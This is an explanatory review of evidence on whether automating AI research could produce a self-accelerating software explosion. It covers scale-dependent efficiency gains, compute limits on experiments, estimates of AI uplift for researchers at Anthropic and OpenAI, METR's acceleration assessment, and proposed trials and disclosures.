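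Most of the 22,000-fold gain was missing at small scale. Most individual changes to the transformer saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested changes, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard design before 2017. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements not tested in these experiments brought the total to only about 76-fold.

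They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers) for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend is extended to the amounts of compute used in 2023, an early transformer has a 352-fold advantage.

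A second scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020, and a DeepMind team replaced it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" rule, which gives more of the budget to data. At 2023 budgets, this change multiplies efficiency by 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold in all, and that these two changes make up 88% of the rise on a logarithmic scale.

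If this is right, measured progress could have continued for years without important discoveries, simply because companies kept training larger transformers. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their measured efficiency rises 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a standard transformer. The steady progress that Davidson relies on may therefore be due in large part to growth in training compute, which would make his reply weaker than it seems.

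Scale-dependence also leaves a software explosion short of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T². Even a company that knew exactly which experiments to run would face this limit.

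Anson Ho, however, objects in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI that the Gundlach study uses LSTM runs of under 10^17 operations to draw conclusions about models trained with roughly 100,000 or more times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better settings might have improved the LSTMs. Ho still thinks scale-dependence accounts for a large part of the efficiency gains, along with better training data. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, whereas the reconstruction gives only 2.1-fold. He also notes that capabilities improved in the year before his review with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

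Ho concludes that faster software progress implies higher returns to research, which makes an explosion more likely, but that existing estimates of those returns are too high if much of the progress came from growing training runs. Overall, the work made him think an explosion is less likely. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

### Whether small tests can find large gains

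An improvement can need large scale to be useful without needing it to be discovered, and the research often conflates the two. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), the study behind Josephson's article, divides algorithmic advances into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale. It puts the transformer in the second group, with an efficiency gain of 20- to 50-fold. Josephson estimates that advances in the second group account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, and writes that they took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But the paper says that researchers may often first identify them in smaller experiments.

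Their own tests used two sizes of a small language model, the larger with about 165 million parameters. Combining three techniques that they expected to help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. The techniques that they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse than the baseline and the larger one roughly equal to it. This is consistent with their theory, but it doesn't show that those techniques give a large benefit at larger scales. The 99% figure comes from published results, including the original transformer paper, whose runs were very small by current standards.

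It is also uncertain which techniques depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues count "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text, as dependent on scale and estimate their gain at about sevenfold. Gundlach and colleagues treat the same technique as giving a twofold gain at any scale.

Small experiments can make an idea look worse or better than it would at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent idea may look modest or even harmful in small tests, so researchers never try it at the size where it works. Conversely, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The 2020 rule for dividing training budgets is a documented example. It was based partly on small models, and was nearly right at the sizes its developers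 tested but increasingly wasteful beyond them.

Gundlach and colleagues detected that the transformer's advantage grows with scale by testing models of different sizes, thousands of times smaller than current ones. A single small test would have missed the trend. They knew what to look for, unlike researchers choosing among hundreds of new ideas. Still, fitting trends across many small runs takes relatively little compute and a lot of labour, which an AI workforce would have.

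Past research may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected ever-larger training runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Peter Barnett likewise expects scarcity to push researchers to run smaller tests, stop them sooner and pursue ideas that need less compute. Researchers may not have looked very hard for large gains at constant scale, which partly answers Ho's suspicion that if such gains were easy to find, researchers would have found them already.

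But nobody has measured how much such a search would yield. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at very small scale rose perhaps 20-fold in about a decade. A determined effort might achieve more, or there might be little more to gain.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. The group included Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They read Whitfill and Wu's results as suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and they agree that better algorithms would not remove the limit in that case. They consider it unclear whether experiments do need more compute in this way. Small tests may reveal little about what works in the largest models,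 but researchers can already extrapolate from very small models and might learn to do it better. Chan and colleagues conclude that settling the question will take more data.

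## What AI companies' own research shows

Most of the data that could settle the question belongs to a few AI companies. They have begun to publish some of it, and outsiders have estimated some of the rest from company accounts, code statistics and interviews with staff.

### Where the chips go

Experiments take up most of the compute that companies use to develop models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, including any training that did not feed directly into a public product. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, who found similar ratios for Chinese companies.

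These figures seem to conflict with the press report that Whitfill and Wu relied on, according to which OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in the same year. The two sources may distinguish experiments from training differently. Whitfill and Wu's regressions require only that the ratio of research to training compute be constant, so its level doesn't affect their results. But it does affect how many tests a company can run. If each test must use 1% of the compute of a full training run, a company that uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for training can run 900 tests per training run, compared with 33 at the press report's ratio.

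The 90% is a share of compute, not of the whole research budget, which also pays for staff and the AI systems that help them. It therefore cannot be used as the compute weight γ.

AI workers need chips too, and a company can move chips from one use to another. In *Krishna Rao* (2026), an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best, Anthropic's chief financial officer described a single pool of compute that the company uses to develop models, speed up its own work, and serve customers. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the beginning of the year, and it could still be small. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on inference for research.

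AI workers and experiments use the same pool of chips, so adding AI workers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and labour and compute have equal weights with σ = 1. The company then progresses fastest by giving half of its research chips to AI workers and half to experiments. Its progress is about 30% slower than if it had the same AI labour without using any chips for it and could use them all for experiments. If σ is below 1, the best split shifts towards experiments as AI workers become more efficient, because a few chips then supply all the labour the company can use. Once AI does nearly all research, a falling share for inference would therefore suggest that labour and compute are complements. The rise at OpenAI is weak evidence on this question, since its models were also taking over work that people used to do.

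### From faster researchers to faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The card reported a staff survey in which the typical uplift was fourfold. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company could tell what question Anthropic had asked its staff.

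Under his strict definition, uplift is fourfold if the company would do just as well with no AI help but with every employee working four times as fast, including in meetings. Such a speedup is worth much more than having four times as many employees, and more than having AI write three quarters of the code.

Greenblatt models the speed of algorithmic progress as labour speed to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, quadrupling labour speed makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. The implied elasticity is ln 1.75 / ln 4, or about 0.40, so a 10% increase in labour speed makes AI progress about 4% faster.

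The exponent of 0.55 is a judgement. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, guessed in July 2026 that research would go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5, which implies an elasticity of about 0.55 (ln 2 / ln 3.5). This is higher than 0.40 because Kwa's guess covers only research and leaves out the third of progress that Greenblatt assigns to larger training runs. The two estimates aren't independent, because Kwa took the exponent from Greenblatt.

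| Whose estimate | Uplift needed for a doubling | What doubles | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt interprets its system card | about 40 | all AI progress | 0.19 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Greenblatt | about 8 | all AI progress | 0.33 |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 | all AI progress | 0.42 |
| Kwa | 3.5 | AI research | 0.55 |

*Greenblatt's elasticity is slightly higher here than at a fourfold uplift because his formula for overall progress does not have a constant elasticity.*

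Anthropic's figure comes from its statement that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this claim if Anthropic was using "uplift" in the same sense he does. Nobody has published the data needed to tell which row is right.

Even an exact measurement at this level would reveal little about the maximum speed-up. With a compute weight of 0.45, a fourfold uplift makes research 2.1 times as fast if σ = 1 and 1.9 times as fast if ρ = −0.4, the value for manufacturing. Yet the speed-up has no maximum if σ = 1 and a maximum of about sevenfold if ρ = −0.4. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

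### How large the uplift is

Greenblatt's best guess in April was an uplift of about 1.55, which by his formula would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa estimated a higher figure from Anthropic's code statistics. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

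Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.8. The result barely changes when he makes the two kinds of work complements or substitutes. If they are strong complements, AI must have made coding enormously faster for output to rise eightfold, and researchers have gained a lot of time for other work. If they are close substitutes, researchers have shifted most of their time to coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output. (The elasticity here is between two kinds of labour, and says nothing about how well either replaces chips.)

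The larger doubt is about the code, because developers in a METR trial in early 2025 wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa corrects for this, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. His central estimate is about 2.5, which makes research about 1.65 times as fast with the 0.55 exponent. Kwa presents the modelling as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

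### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct look inside an AI company so far. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. The team examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

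METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, according to Lorica, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

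METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. This fits with the Mythos Preview system card, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, where Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research and says that interviews with the people involved confirmed this. So at least one large jump in capability is poor evidence of what AI labour can do.

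The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result also gives reason to reconsider Anthropic's statement in April that its acceleration was well short of a doubling caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

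Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to experiment compute. METR observed nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but this forecast is for a company that keeps buying chips.

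### Compute kept growing

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they are only a rough guide to research compute.

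Compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up, because compute was already growing in the earlier period. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But research compute is different from training compute, as the estimates for OpenAI show, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute is the likelier explanation.

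He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable. A sensible company would then increase its research compute in proportion to the uplift. With Greenblatt's exponents, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and compute for 45%. Applying labour's share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

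Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from records. The actual increase may have been smaller, because companies order chips well in advance and lose revenue when they move them from customers to researchers. If Anthropic increased its research compute by less than the uplift, more of the gain is due to AI.

The difference changes how much uplift the METR result requires. If AI assistance, together with any extra experiments it prompted, made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, then algorithmic progress must be 2.2 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. This takes an uplift of about 4.2 if research compute stayed on its earlier trend, close to the survey figure that Greenblatt had thought very unlikely in April. If research compute rose above its trend in step with labour, an uplift of 2.2 is enough, slightly below Kwa's central estimate.

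Tadepalli's scenario would also make σ hard to estimate from company data. If a company expands labour and experiment compute together, the CES function predicts the same progress whether the two are near-perfect substitutes or cannot replace each other at all.

Kwa projects that if research compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. Labour would account for a twofold gain and compute for a 2.5-fold one, so only the twofold gain would remain with a fixed stock of chips. None of the evidence from Anthropic or OpenAI comes from a period when labour became more productive while experiment compute stayed constant, so it cannot show directly what would happen in a software explosion.

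### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ by asking only whether each improvement in AI currently adds enough research effort to produce the next one at least as quickly. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

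Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

returns to research × research effort gained per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

The researchers use 1 for the returns to research. They take the last quantity from the relationship between index scores and training compute, in which a model gains about 6.5 points when its compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The remaining quantity, the increase in research effort per point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

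A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, those points double research effort. With returns of 1, this is just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer than the last.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If AI went from providing no uplift to multiplying research effort by four over the same period, effort grew by ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half.

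Even 9% is probably too high, because it relies on the Mythos Preview survey, which Cunningham and colleagues think very likely overstates the uplift. It also assumes that uplift raises all research effort in proportion, although faster researchers still have to share the same chips. The table corrects for this with Greenblatt's exponent and adds the lower estimates of uplift.

| Uplift over 16 index points | Effort per point if labour were the only input | Effort per point with a labour exponent of 0.55 |
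|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| 2.8 (Kwa, from code output) | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess in April) | 2.7% | 1.5% |

*The threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration is about 15% if the returns to research are 1.*

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. If efficiency instead rose tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the returns to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% figure would then exceed the threshold, but every figure corrected for compute would still be below it. The threshold would rise if much of the measured progress came from scale-dependent improvements, because better algorithms would then add fewer points without larger training runs.

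The estimates are also averages over a period in which AI's contribution grew quickly. Kwa reports that code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The latest index points have probably added more research effort than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues, who published before METR's assessment of Anthropic, expect the figure to keep rising. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

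Passing the threshold would show only that progress was accelerating at that moment. If labour and compute are complements, each further point adds less research effort as experiments become scarce, and the figure could fall back below 15%. How soon that happens depends on σ, so even with this calibration, the dispute about substitution must eventually be settled.

### Trials and surveys

The most direct test that Cunningham and colleagues propose is a randomised trial. A company would assign its teams different amounts of research labour and experiment compute by lottery, then compare their progress. Random assignment would address the problem in Tadepalli's scenario, where labour and compute rise together. The trial would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour.

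A second advantage of AI labour is that a company can vary it enormously. With equal weights, doubling a team's labour makes research 1.41 times as fast at σ = 1 and 1.38 times as fast at ρ = −0.4. No trial with a realistic number of teams could detect that difference. Multiplying labour by 100 makes research 10 times as fast in the first case and 3.9 times as fast in the second. A company can hardly multiply its human staff by 100, but it might run 100 times as many AI agents on a small project.

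It could also keep labour fixed and cut compute. In the CES function, a team with a hundredth of its usual compute would work at 10% of its normal pace if σ = 1 and at about 4% if ρ = −0.4, an equally large relative gap. This version needs no extra chips, but it does need researchers willing to work with so little compute.

Such a trial would be easiest to run on small models over a few weeks, but the result might not apply to the largest models. If useful experiments have to grow as the largest models grow, a team working on small models would never face the compute shortage. A short trial would also give teams little time to find ways of working that need less compute, so the measured σ could be lower than it would be over a year.

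The cheapest proposal is a survey. Managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. The first two answers would help establish the compute weight, which researchers currently put anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The third would show how much teams duplicate one another's work. But for the same reason as in the trials, estimates about doubling would provide almost no information about σ. For that, managers would have to estimate the effects of much larger changes, which they have never experienced.

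Companies could also publish more of what they already record. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose the training compute of recent models and their research spending, broken down into staff, experiments and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measures of how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company allocates compute, and provides a first snapshot of both. A series of such figures would show whether research compute has been rising in step with uplift, as Tadepalli supposes.
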